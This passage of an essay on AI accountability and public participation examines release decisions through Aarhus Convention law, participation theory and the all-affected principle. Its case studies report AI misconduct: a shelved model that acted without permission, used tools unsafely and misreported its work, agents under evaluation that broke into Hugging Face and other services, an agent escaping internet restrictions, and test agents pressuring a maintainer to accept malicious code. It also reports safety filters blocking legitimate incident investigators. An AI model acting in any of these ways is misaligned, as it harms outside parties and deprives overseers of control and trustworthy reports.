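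Courts come closest to meeting all four conditions. They can order a company to produce documents, question its witnesses under oath, rule against it and make it pay. But a court needs someone with the right to sue, and it decides only whether the defendant obeyed the law. SB 53 gives members of the public no such right, and it leaves developers to write most of their own release rules. A judge therefore has few standards for assessing a release decision until it has caused a kind of harm the law already recognises.

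These forums might make up for each other's weaknesses. A journalist might uncover a problem, for example, which leads a customer to complain and a legislator to act. Bovens's example of the ombudsman shows that forums can work together this way, but in his example they have settled roles, and everyone knows who reports to whom. With release decisions, the people asking about harm to outsiders usually have no right to an answer, while the shareholders and judges who do have one tend to ask about other things.

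### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had designed the model to carry out long tasks in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, with little human help.

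Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in testing, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. It had also become more persistent on difficult tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

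NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers had flagged the behaviour. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision simply to OpenAI. These accounts identify who explained the decision, but not who at OpenAI made it.

They also get very few numbers. OpenAI did publish one on unauthorised behaviour when it released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model did so in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. For GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain said only that the model had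 done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal did not report which ones, so the rate of unauthorised behaviour might have risen slightly or enormously.

Even OpenAI's 0% figure needed outside scrutiny. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The institute ran a different test, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would have had a more favourable impression.

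A business that had planned around the model might have thought the decision too cautious and wanted to argue for a limited release. Someone more worried might have asked whether staff were still using the model, since cancelling a release does not by itself end internal use. Neither could have objected beforehand, because OpenAI had not announced that it was making a decision. Afterwards, they could write to the company or to a newspaper.

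SB 53 would not have helped them much, because OpenAI was not deploying the model and so owed no public report on it. The law makes some sense, because an unreleased model is usually less dangerous. But it means a company owes the public less of an explanation for withholding a model than for releasing it.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Checking whether it met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed would have required both models' results on the same two evaluations, and the September reports didn't even name those evaluations.

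OpenAI may well have made the right choice in September, when its own researchers' findings led it to give up a launch planned for the following month. But a company can decide well without being accountable. If OpenAI had released the model despite the same findings, the public would have received more documentation but would have had no more power to object beforehand.

### The Medicare hearing

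OpenAI has also answered questions at an Australian parliamentary hearing, after one of its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The hearing was about this incident rather than a model release. Rai calls the system an experimental model, and the Australians whose records Medicare holds had not chosen to use it.

The hearing is a much better example of a forum than anything in the GPT-6.1 Astra case. It met the second and third conditions, because its members were there to question OpenAI and a parliamentary inquiry can publish its conclusions. It also fits the participation model unusually well, because many of the people affected elect the members of the Australian parliament, even though OpenAI does not get its power from that parliament.

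The first and fourth conditions are less certain to be met. Parliaments have little power over executives and documents in another country, so they depend largely on the company's willingness to cooperate. A committee holding a hearing cannot fine anyone and, much like Bovens's ombudsman, can only recommend that ministers, regulators or the whole parliament act. The company has to take the questions seriously only if it believes that one of them might do so.

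The hearing also took place months after the event, too late to undo whatever access the agent had gained to information in the portal. It could still usefully influence how OpenAI contains its next experimental agent, but if a release decision were reviewed on the same timetable, it would be too late to change it. Smaller and poorer countries may not even get a hearing. Grant and Keohane observe that holding the powerful to account requires power, and a large company has more reason to attend a hearing in a rich country whose market it values.

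### Who can say no?

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues published a proposal meant to make such questions easier to ask. They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier models to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

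The paper sets a minimum for each answer to keep companies from replying with vague reassurances. Each answer must include the name of the person responsible for the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has either used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything can say so.

OpenAI's explanation of GPT-6.1 Astra would fail this test. The company stopped a release, and the date it confirmed this is public, but the reported account has no named owner and no measurement. Its account of another incident comes closer to passing. On 20 September an agent in training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Outsiders can at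 least compare those times with the response times in the next incident.

The main practical proposal is for the company to write a decision record before it acts. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would later add what happened. An independent supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary. Challengers' names would stay confidential to protect junior staff, but the name of anyone who overrode a warning would not.

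Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to cover earlier choices as well as releases. Before a company decides whether to release a model, its staff choose which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, and those choices may determine the outcome.

Naming one person risks making them a scapegoat. The underlying difficulty is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its chief, or each person according to their own contribution. The last is the fairest, but it requires evidence of each person's contribution, which a decision record would preserve. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the named person should not carry the blame for a whole institution's failure. They also want reviewers to judge how a person made a decision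 rather than how it turned out, because otherwise people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

A record alone would only provide answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that "if the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." They therefore propose a supervisor with an employee's access to the company, paid from a pooled fund, who could halt certain training runs, releases and uses of autonomous agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators similar access, but as far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can see, no laboratory has described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. The evaluators would have excellent information but could not impose consequences, which are part of Bovens's definition of accountability.

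The third measure consists of two published figures for each new model: how long the company took to build it and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. The July attack on Hugging Face shows why delay matters. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit two months later. The paper treats a growing gap between the two figures as a warning sign, but acknowledges that a review's speed does not determine its quality.

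Nobody has yet shown that any of this works in an AI company. The evidence is mostly analogies with fifty older practices, from football referees to bank supervision, and three of the four contributors disclose that they work on tools for this sort of decision review. For now, they ask companies only to publish the records and figures voluntarily. A contract giving an outsider the power to stop a release would come later, followed by legislation. By the paper's own standard, the first step alone would leave a company no more accountable than it is today.

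Such a record could still be worth having, because a parliamentary committee that had it would know whom to call, which warnings to ask about and whether anyone had overruled them.

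## Whether disclosure after the decision counts as participation

Participation means taking part in a decision while the outcome is still open. A parliamentary committee that questions a developer about last month's release is holding the company to account, but it did not participate in the decision to release the model.

The hospitals in the earlier example, which want a model for finding software flaws, participate only if they can put their case to the people who will decide, before they decide, with some chance of changing their minds. If the developer publishes its list of partners, the hospitals only learn the result. If they can appeal after it turns them down, they only have a way to complain. Surveying them beforehand is a borderline case, because the developer may use their answers in its decision. But respondents often don't know which decision their answers will affect, so they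 can't argue for one option over another.

### Degrees of participation

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, published the best-known scale of participation in 1969, a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials pretend to involve people while trying to win them over or cure them of their objections. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. People may hear about a plan, comment on it or even sit on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people a real share of power.

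Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, apply Arnstein's suspicions about public participation to AI companies, which choose the questions they ask the public and judge for themselves whether the answers are feasible. Cohen and Suzor quote her warning that participation allows powerholders to "claim that all sides were considered" while nothing changes.

The political scientist Archon Fung argued in 2006 that a single ladder of participation is too simple. He asked separately who takes part, how they communicate and how much power they have. He also doubted that giving citizens more power is always better, since in some settings an advisory role is enough.

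| | Arnstein's rung | Who takes part | How they communicate | How much power they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Informing | Anyone who reads it, mostly specialists | The company writes, others read | None over the decision |
| Comment period | Consultation | Anyone who writes in, often organised groups | Written arguments and proposals | Advice, which the decision-maker can reject |
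| Binding vote | Delegated power | Everyone with a right to vote | A choice between fixed options | The final say on the question asked |

The vote gives the public the most power, but voters can only answer the question on the ballot. A hospital that wanted access on different terms could say so in a comment.

### When the options have closed

If Fung is right that advice can be enough, participation does not require a veto. It does require some possibility of influence, and this is where publishing reasons afterwards falls short:

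1. People participate in a decision only if they could influence it.
2. They can influence it only while the decision-maker still has more than one option open.
3. When a developer publishes its reasons after deciding, its options have closed.
4. So people who read those reasons have not participated in the decision.

Under the first premise, people can participate without getting their way. A voter on the losing side has participated, because the vote could have gone differently. The second premise is harder to apply than it looks, because an option can remain formally open long after everyone involved has stopped considering it. The third is a factual claim, and some releases cast doubt on it.

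### The Aarhus standard

Environmental lawyers have spent two decades arguing about when an option is really open. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty signed in Denmark in 1998, gives people a right to take part in official decisions about projects such as landfills and power stations. It binds governments rather than companies and does not cover the release of AI models, but its standard is easy to borrow. Under the treaty, printed in FCDO's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), a government must tell the people concerned early on what someone proposes to do, what the possible decisions are and which authority will decide. Article 6 then sets three conditions for participation:

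1. Early involvement: people can take part while all options are open.
2. Due account: the authority takes proper account of the outcome of the participation when it decides.
3. Reasons: the authority publishes its decision with the reasons for it.

A committee of legal experts considers complaints that a government has broken the treaty. The committee is strict about timing in the findings collected in *Case Law ACCC 2004 2025* (2026), a digest from EEB, a network of environmental groups. In a British case about lagoons, it held that a decision to permit an activity can never meet the first condition if the activity has already begun. A late procedure still falls short if the authority has a formal power to refuse but hardly ever uses it. In a Slovak case, the committee reasoned that once a plant has been built, political and commercial pressures make it unrealistic to reopen the choice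 of technology.

The public must also be able to see that options are still open. Lithuanian officials titled a plan "overhead power line" and described only overhead lines in their public notice and brochures. They could still legally have chosen an underground cable, but the committee found that they had given people a strong impression that the matter was settled.

The second condition allows an authority to have a favourite option and promote it. But people must be able to suggest others, and the authority must consider their suggestions and explain why it rejects them. A developer could meet all three conditions and still release the model as planned.

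The committee has also ruled that ten working days were too few for public comment on a major landfill, and "manifestly" too few for a Portuguese project with 1,776 files of technical documents. It treats 20 working days as the minimum for reading and commenting on an environmental assessment. It also criticised Czech officials for holding a hearing that ran from 10 a.m. until 3 a.m. the next day.

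By this standard, Anthropic did well at giving reasons in its documents of 7 April 2026 on Mythos Preview, but failed to involve the public early. The company had not asked the public anything, so it had no responses to take into account.

### Reversible, repeated and irreversible releases

A developer arguably keeps its options open after releasing a model that it hosts, because it can switch the model off. Anthropic took down Fable 5 after the US government intervened, but without that kind of pressure a company has good reasons to leave a model up once customers have built products on it. The Slovak reasoning applies here too. A reversible release is better seen as creating a second decision, whether to keep the model available. Disclosure on release day comes too late for the decision to release the model, but early enough for this second one.

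The same applies to a staged release. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it said it hoped for a wider release, so outsiders had about two months to object before Fable 5 came out. But they had no draft decision to respond to and no invitation to comment.

The strongest argument for counting disclosure after a decision as participation is that companies release models repeatedly. If readers criticise the safeguards on one model and the company improves them on the next, those readers have influenced a decision. This works well for questions that return with every model, such as which requests a filter should block, but badly for new ones. Comments on the system card for Opus 4.6 would have been little help in deciding who should get a model that could write 181 working Firefox exploits. The Aarhus committee rejected a similar argument in an Albanian case, finding that involving the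 public in later stages could not make up for officials having approved a project's location without them. The people who lose out from one release also may not be the ones who gain from a better decision about the next.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no further decision to make about that model, because it can't take the weights back. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can prevent or limit that decision beforehand. The third premise is plainly true in this case. A company that plans to publish weights has the strongest reason to circulate a draft system card first, because it can't correct a mistake that a reader spots afterwards.

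### Comment periods in government and at Microsoft

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency that wants to make a rule normally publishes a proposal, invites written comments and considers them before issuing and explaining the final version. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored significant comments. This procedure, usually called notice and comment, can meet all three Aarhus conditions and gives people a way to enforce them. It is still only consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and companies with lawyers on staff find it much easier to use than their customers do.

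On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, published a draft code of conduct for those models and opened it to public comment for six weeks. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Among other things, it requires the models never to resist correction or shutdown.

The company consulted early in one respect, because it had not trained any of its current models on the code and planned to revise the draft before using it from 2027 onward, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Commenters got about 30 working days, which is more than the Aarhus minimum for an environmental assessment, a document that may be far longer than the code. Microsoft AI also asked some open questions, such as whether "human flourishing"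 is a concrete enough idea to test and how the code should deal with systems of several AI agents.

The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that the draft had already been in development for five to six months and followed consultations with experts. Microsoft AI had also spoken to business partners and held focus groups with members of the public. By September, some positions looked firm. The draft declares that the company's models are not conscious and rejects the idea that they might have rights. A reader who disagreed could say so, but might reasonably have felt, like the Lithuanians with their overhead power line, that the decision had already been made.

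The consultation also did not cover releases. Microsoft wanted feedback on its principles for how models behave, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). Microsoft says the code does not replace its safety, legal or governance processes, according to Infobae's *Microsoft comparte el Código de Conducta que guiará el desarrollo* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of the rule on shutdown, but note that it leaves open who holds the switch and who decides to use it. Nobody could use this comment period to argue that Microsoft should delay a particular model or offer it to hospitals first.

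The six weeks for comments ended in late October, and Microsoft AI does not appear to have published a revised code or an account of the comments since, so it is not yet clear what they changed. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* says the company plans to publish what it learned along with the revision, which is due by the end of the year. That could satisfy the third condition if it explains why Microsoft AI rejected particular proposals, but not if it only summarizes popular themes. Either way, the company runs the consultation, judges the comments and decides what to report. The Aarhus committee does not allow governments to leave participation entirely to a project's developer, and it expects comments to go to the public authority. Microsoft AI's code is voluntary and has no public authority behind it, so comments can only go to the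 company.

The exercise was a real consultation on a rulebook, held early enough that it could have influenced the rules, but whether it did is still unknown.

### Secrecy, delay and rivals

Companies have serious reasons for not consulting the public about a release. These reasons can show that the drawbacks of participation outweigh its benefits, but they don't make later disclosure a form of participation.

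Disclosure can help attackers. If Anthropic had opened a consultation on Mythos Preview in February and published its evidence, criminals and intelligence services would have learned what the model could do before software makers had fixed any vulnerabilities. The model's weights would also have become a more attractive target for thieves.

That is a good argument against publishing everything early, but people can discuss whether hospitals should get access before banks without seeing any exploits. The harder problem is that they would need to know such a model existed or was likely to exist soon, and even that could be sensitive.

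The Aarhus Convention allows secrecy only through limited exceptions. Governments may exempt defence projects case by case, and may refuse to release environmental information if doing so would harm public security or certain commercial interests. They must interpret those grounds for refusal narrowly, give reasons and release whatever they can separate from the secret part. When an emergency is imminent, the authorities must immediately pass on information that could help people protect themselves. At present, an AI developer usually decides for itself what is too dangerous to share, so it can claim similar exceptions without accepting the limits on them.

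The second objection is that delay does harm. While the public debates a model that finds software flaws, the flaws remain, and somebody else may find them. But consultation need not delay a release by its full length. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, as long as Microsoft AI's comment period. A consultation could in principle have run during those weeks, although the evidence was still changing and early commenters would not have known about some of the worst incidents. American agencies have a similar problem and may skip notice and comment when they have good cause, such as an emergency.

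Another objection is that rivals will not wait, so a company that pauses may lose ground without making the world safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Dario Amodei sees a similar problem for democracies, which feel they must stay ahead of China. The objection is probably the strongest of the three against a single company consulting on every release. It is weaker against a law that imposes the same waiting period on all developers in a large market, and weaker still against consultations that delay no release. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that rivals have accepted checks before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

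### Partial answers

A company could avoid both secrecy and delay by consulting the public on its rules instead of on each release. It could put its safety framework out for comment, change it in response and then apply it quickly to each new model. Under Article 8 of the *Aarhus Convention*, governments should similarly promote public participation in drafting general rules "while options are still open". The committee also accepts decisions made in tiers, where the public helps settle the broad choice first and each later stage deals only with what remains. In a Czech case, it let officials leave exact designs for later, provided the public could take part when those designs were decided.

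Consultation on rules could have let critics argue for keeping Anthropic's pledge to pause before the company dropped it in February 2026. However, the restriction of Mythos Preview two months later was not based on any published rule, so a consultation on the framework would not have covered it unless someone had proposed a threshold for cyber capability. And if the final rules promise only that the company will "consider" a safeguard, the company decides whether to adopt it after the consultation, when the public is no longer involved.

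A company could also consult a few representatives who have passed security checks and can see confidential evidence before the decision. A hospital representative could then ask for earlier access without alerting attackers. But the representative could not tell the hospitals what the evidence showed, so the hospitals would have difficulty judging whether their representative had argued well. If the company chose the representatives and could ignore them, Arnstein would call the arrangement placation. It seems most promising for narrow questions on which hospitals can settle their position in advance, such as the order in which organisations get access.

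Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a company delay publishing parts of a decision record for a stated reason and period, but never hide that the record exists. This is a sensible way to protect secrets while ensuring that they eventually come out, but for the release in question it helps only with accountability, not participation. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves warn about dissent that a company logs after the fact, since such a record proves that someone heard the objection but not that it could have changed anything.

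### The power to contest decisions

Cohen and Suzor argue that people outside a company need ways to challenge its decisions collectively, before or after it makes them, and that those in power are more likely to listen if they expect a challenge. They set three conditions: people must be able to organise, power must be divided among bodies that can check one another, and there must be sources of information that the company does not control.

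Their example of how this works is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, often unlawfully. It came to light through several channels, so people who got nowhere through one could try another. Recipients complained, a whistleblower went to the press, lawyers brought class actions, and an ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission investigated.

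Cohen and Suzor present contestation as a complement to participation, and also want public interest groups to help write the rules. But their reasoning suggests a stronger view, that the power to contest a decision matters more than a say beforehand. A company that runs a consultation controls the agenda, while people who object to a decision choose what to raise. Interview studies that Cohen and Suzor cite find that commercial laboratories tend to ask for quick comments on narrow questions. General-purpose models also acquire new uses after release, so many of the people affected could not have known in advance that they had anything to say.

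This argument is fairly convincing for releases that a company can reverse. It fails for published weights, because a successful challenge can't bring them back. Robodebt also shows a drawback of relying on challenges, since people had to suffer from the scheme before they could help to end it.

People who challenge a decision also need a way to have it reviewed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) calls for a "credible second look", meaning an impartial review on a published timetable and a remedy that corrects the rule as well as the individual outcome. Abiri doubts that companies can provide this alone, because a fair appeals procedure does not justify the company's power in the first place.

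Courts could review release decisions afterward if more people had the right to sue, but Cohen and Suzor point out that this would achieve little on its own. Judges can enforce limits on AI deployment only once those limits are in law, and the public would again need a say before lawmakers write them.

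## Who is affected, and who has a claim to a voice

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and has agreed to listen to outsiders before deciding whether to release it. The developer can't listen to everyone, so it needs a way to tell strong claims to a voice from weak ones. It may also want to know why outsiders have any claim at all.

### Four claimants

A model's owners have the simplest claim to a voice. They paid for the model, their staff built it, and a court may make them pay if it does damage. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter in a book on democratic theory, gives the example of a man choosing a charity, which is his choice because the money is his. Liability strengthens the owners' claim, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But it gives them that reason only for harms that a court would recognise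 and the company could afford. Unlike the man's donation, releasing a model can also put other people's computers at risk.

Experts can claim that they would decide better. In most universities the person who teaches a course also sets the exam, and *Who Should Decide?* defends this by arguing that it tends to produce the fairest and best-designed exams. The same argument could apply to releasing frontier models, because very few people can judge what a model can do and a mistake could do serious harm.

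Experts can agree about a model's abilities and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining how his company's approach to guardrails differs from Anthropic's. Altman thinks the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Both companies employ excellent researchers, so the disagreement probably doesn't come from a difference in knowledge. Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, adds that rule by the knowledgeable would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together. That would be a loss, though I suspect it would not be the main concern of most hospital patients.

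An elected government can claim to act for everyone in its country, including people who have never used the model. It can bind all developers at once, so that a careful company doesn't fall behind a careless one, and voters can remove it. Austin doubts that the United States currently fits this description, because executives and officials settle so much in private meetings while Congress does little. In September 2026 President Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory power against AI companies if they tried to slow development. A better government would resolve much of this complaint, but it would still be accountable only to its own voters.

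People affected by a model's release have a claim to a voice in the decision, even if they don't own the model, understand it or have a vote in the country where the decision is made. The political theorist Warren (2017) traces this claim to a basic intuition about democracy that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise forces they can hardly control will shape those lives.

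People can have access to a model without having a say in decisions about its release. An essay on New Global Politics points out that democracy is also about making decisions together, but companies sometimes talk of "democratising" AI when they mean that more people can use it. Wider access can also be dangerous. The GovAI paper *Democratising AI* gives the example of a tool that people could easily repurpose to discover toxins for chemical weapons.

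### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle states that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Even if every American approved, the people in the path of the storms would have been harmed without having a say.

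A model release has the same structure, since one private organisation in one country makes the decision and its effects reach almost everywhere. One difference is that much of the harm depends on other people's choices, such as a criminal's decision to use the model, which makes it harder to predict who will suffer.

The political scientist Robert Dahl applied the principle only to governments and thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw that it might extend the vote beyond a country's borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Many of the contributors to Fung and Gray's book also apply the principle to companies.

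*Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) argues that the principle, taken strictly, includes nearly everyone. If our developer gives the model to fifty firms, the list of people affected is fairly short. If it publishes the weights, the list might include anyone who relies on a computer. Under the principle, the decision should depend on the people on the list, but the list itself depends on what the developer decides.

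The way out of this circle is to include everyone any of the options might affect. Someone also has to choose the options, so people who might be affected by options that could have been considered but weren't must be included too. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore includes everyone who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". He concludes that, ideally, everyone in the world would vote on everything.

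Goodin doesn't think it matters if this includes too many people. He reasons that people with nothing at stake will vote at random, so their votes won't affect the outcome. This seems doubtful for AI, because someone with no stake in a hospital's computer security may still have strong feelings about the company that made the model. Goodin accepts that a global democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people have so little sympathy for strangers. It also wouldn't include future generations, who can't vote and would need someone to act for them.

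The principle is more useful if it doesn't have to mean giving people a vote. Fung and Gray describe a modest version in which somebody should investigate when a decision hurts people who have no influence over it. Influence can also mean a chance to speak, or a rule that requires the decision-maker to review the effects on others.

*Who Should Decide?* still rejects the principle as a general rule. A rejected suitor may be deeply affected by someone's choice of husband, but has no right to take part in that choice. The chapter suggests that the interests of affected people usually matter to how a decision is made, but only sometimes to who makes it. On this view, a developer might treat a hospital fairly by carefully considering the hospital's interests, without consulting it.

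The analogy with marriage is weak here because nobody has a right to marry a particular person, whereas a hospital has a right not to have its systems broken into. A developer that doesn't consult the hospital is also likely to misjudge its interests. It might assume, for example, that the hospital can install a software patch in a day.

### The all-subjected principle

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which all and only those subject to a decision should have a say in it. People are subject to a decision if it coerces them by threatening penalties or, on another reading, if it gives them orders that claim authority over them. The principle explains why citizens vote on their country's laws and foreigners with an interest in those laws usually don't.

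When an American company releases a general-purpose model to users around the world, it hardly coerces them, since they can stop using the model even after accepting its terms of use. If a criminal uses the model to steal records from a hospital in Kenya, the company has not given the hospital any orders. If the US government forbids the company to serve a particular country, only the company is subject to the order, not the people who lose access. Under the principle, the company has a say in American AI law because it must obey that law, but the hospital has no say in the release.

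Some readings are much broader. *Who Should Decide?* notes that an American law against theft on American territory applies to everyone, because anyone might go there. But that would at most give everyone a say in the law on theft.

The chapter also contains an objection to treating coercion as special. If coercion is bad because it takes away people's options, other things do that too. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers takes away more of its options than most laws do. I find this convincing for release decisions, because a developer's power over outsiders mostly doesn't involve giving them orders. The all-subjected principle leaves out the people with the most to lose. Using the all-affected principle instead would include so many people that a developer couldn't tell whom to consult first.

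### Grounds for a stronger claim

One solution is to weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects them relative to everyone else. Angell and Huseby discuss this rule and compare it with a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. The second rule lets people show what matters to them, but they would need to know which decisions were coming, and developers rarely announce those in advance.

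Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, analyse control over AI using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. They think some groups' preferences may deserve more weight, and that these weights need to be decided democratically. In their scheme, the first collective choice is whether to develop and deploy a system for a given use at all.

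Some claims are stronger than others, even if we can't weigh them exactly. Severity and probability matter together, because a small risk of death can outweigh a near-certain nuisance. Claims are also stronger when the harm can't be undone, since an apology afterwards is then worth little. People who can't avoid the risk have a stronger claim than those who can stop using a product, and people who get nothing in return for the risk have a stronger claim than those who benefit.

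The table applies these grounds to a general release of the hacking model, from which one country is excluded. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Severity | Probability | Can anyone undo it? | Can they avoid it? | Do they benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Large financial losses | Frequent target, good defences | Mostly | Partly, by spending more on security | Yes, it has staff to use the model |
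| Rural hospital | Delayed treatment, stolen records | Considerable, with old software and few specialists | Not deaths or leaked records | No | Little without skilled staff |
| Volunteer software maintainer | Extra unpaid work, danger to the software's users | High | Partly | By quitting, which leaves users exposed | Yes, if access is affordable |
| Worker whose job is exposed | Lost income | Uncertain | Partly | By retraining, slowly | A little, as a consumer |
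| Citizen of the excluded country | Weaker protection for local services | Depends on who can attack them | Access can come later, but not the lost time | Only if another model is good enough | No |

The rural hospital has the strongest claim on most of these grounds. The bank could lose far more money, but it has capital, insurance and a security team. A developer might also invite the bank in as a partner, so the bank may well get a hearing while the hospital doesn't.

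Software maintainers are an unusual case, because much of the harm would fall on strangers who use their software. If a model finds two hundred flaws in a week, one volunteer may have to repair them all before attackers find them too. A maintainer can tell an AI developer how many flaws one person can handle, which the developer's own tests won't show.

The worker could suffer badly, but has a weaker claim to a voice in this release. If the company withheld the model, a competitor's model might threaten the same job a few months later. The worker has a much stronger claim to a voice in decisions about taxes, retraining and labour law, where a government can do more than a developer.

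Citizens of a country excluded from a model's release have no vote in the country where the decision is made and no standing as customers. Exclusion might still be justified, for example if their government would use the model for attacks. But the developer should at least hear from someone who could explain how exclusion would affect the country's hospitals.

*Who Should Decide?* adds two considerations. Its author, an Italian living in Britain in 2016, had more at stake in that year's American presidential election than in the Brexit referendum, yet felt more wronged by being excluded from the referendum. This was partly because Britain could easily have included its European residents, and partly because they had moved there on terms that the vote might change. Similarly, a developer can hear from a few hospitals much more easily than from the whole world, and it owes something extra to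 customers who have built their work around a model it now wants to withdraw.

None of this determines what the developer should decide. The hospital might want a delay until it has repaired its systems, while the maintainer might want the model immediately to find the flaws first.

### Whom withholding harms

Withholding a model can leave a hospital with security flaws that the model might have found, and patients can suffer the consequences. These people are easy to overlook because nobody can point to an attack that the model carried out.

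Hugging Face ran into a version of this problem in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its staff tried to analyse records of the attack with leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines.

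Hugging Face said that this was not an argument against safety measures, and I agree. But the restrictions delayed the defenders, and Hugging Face got around the restrictions only because it had the skills and hardware to run a large model itself, which a rural hospital probably wouldn't have.

### People harmed before release

The same incident harmed people who had no part in OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI (2026) described it as a security incident during model evaluation, so it did not begin with a customer misusing a product. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the material reached included five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform, but it had to rebuild some systems and advised users to replace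 their access tokens.

Other organisations were affected too, and none had to be an OpenAI customer for that to happen. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, had also disclosed access by OpenAI's agent, and eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) mentions accounts on four public services.

For five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the public did not know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Outsiders can hardly demand a say, or compensation, from a company they cannot identify.

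Dubach notes that the agents involved included GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an internal prototype, so the breach did not involve only an unreleased model. Still, Forlini (2026) traces the breach to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. A consultation held shortly before that model's release would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

Later in July, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pressured a real maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting real-world harm, and the institute contacted the people affected. AISI admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in the test, and a public body ran it, so government control does not by itself protect outsiders.

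### Whether internal deployment needs the same voice

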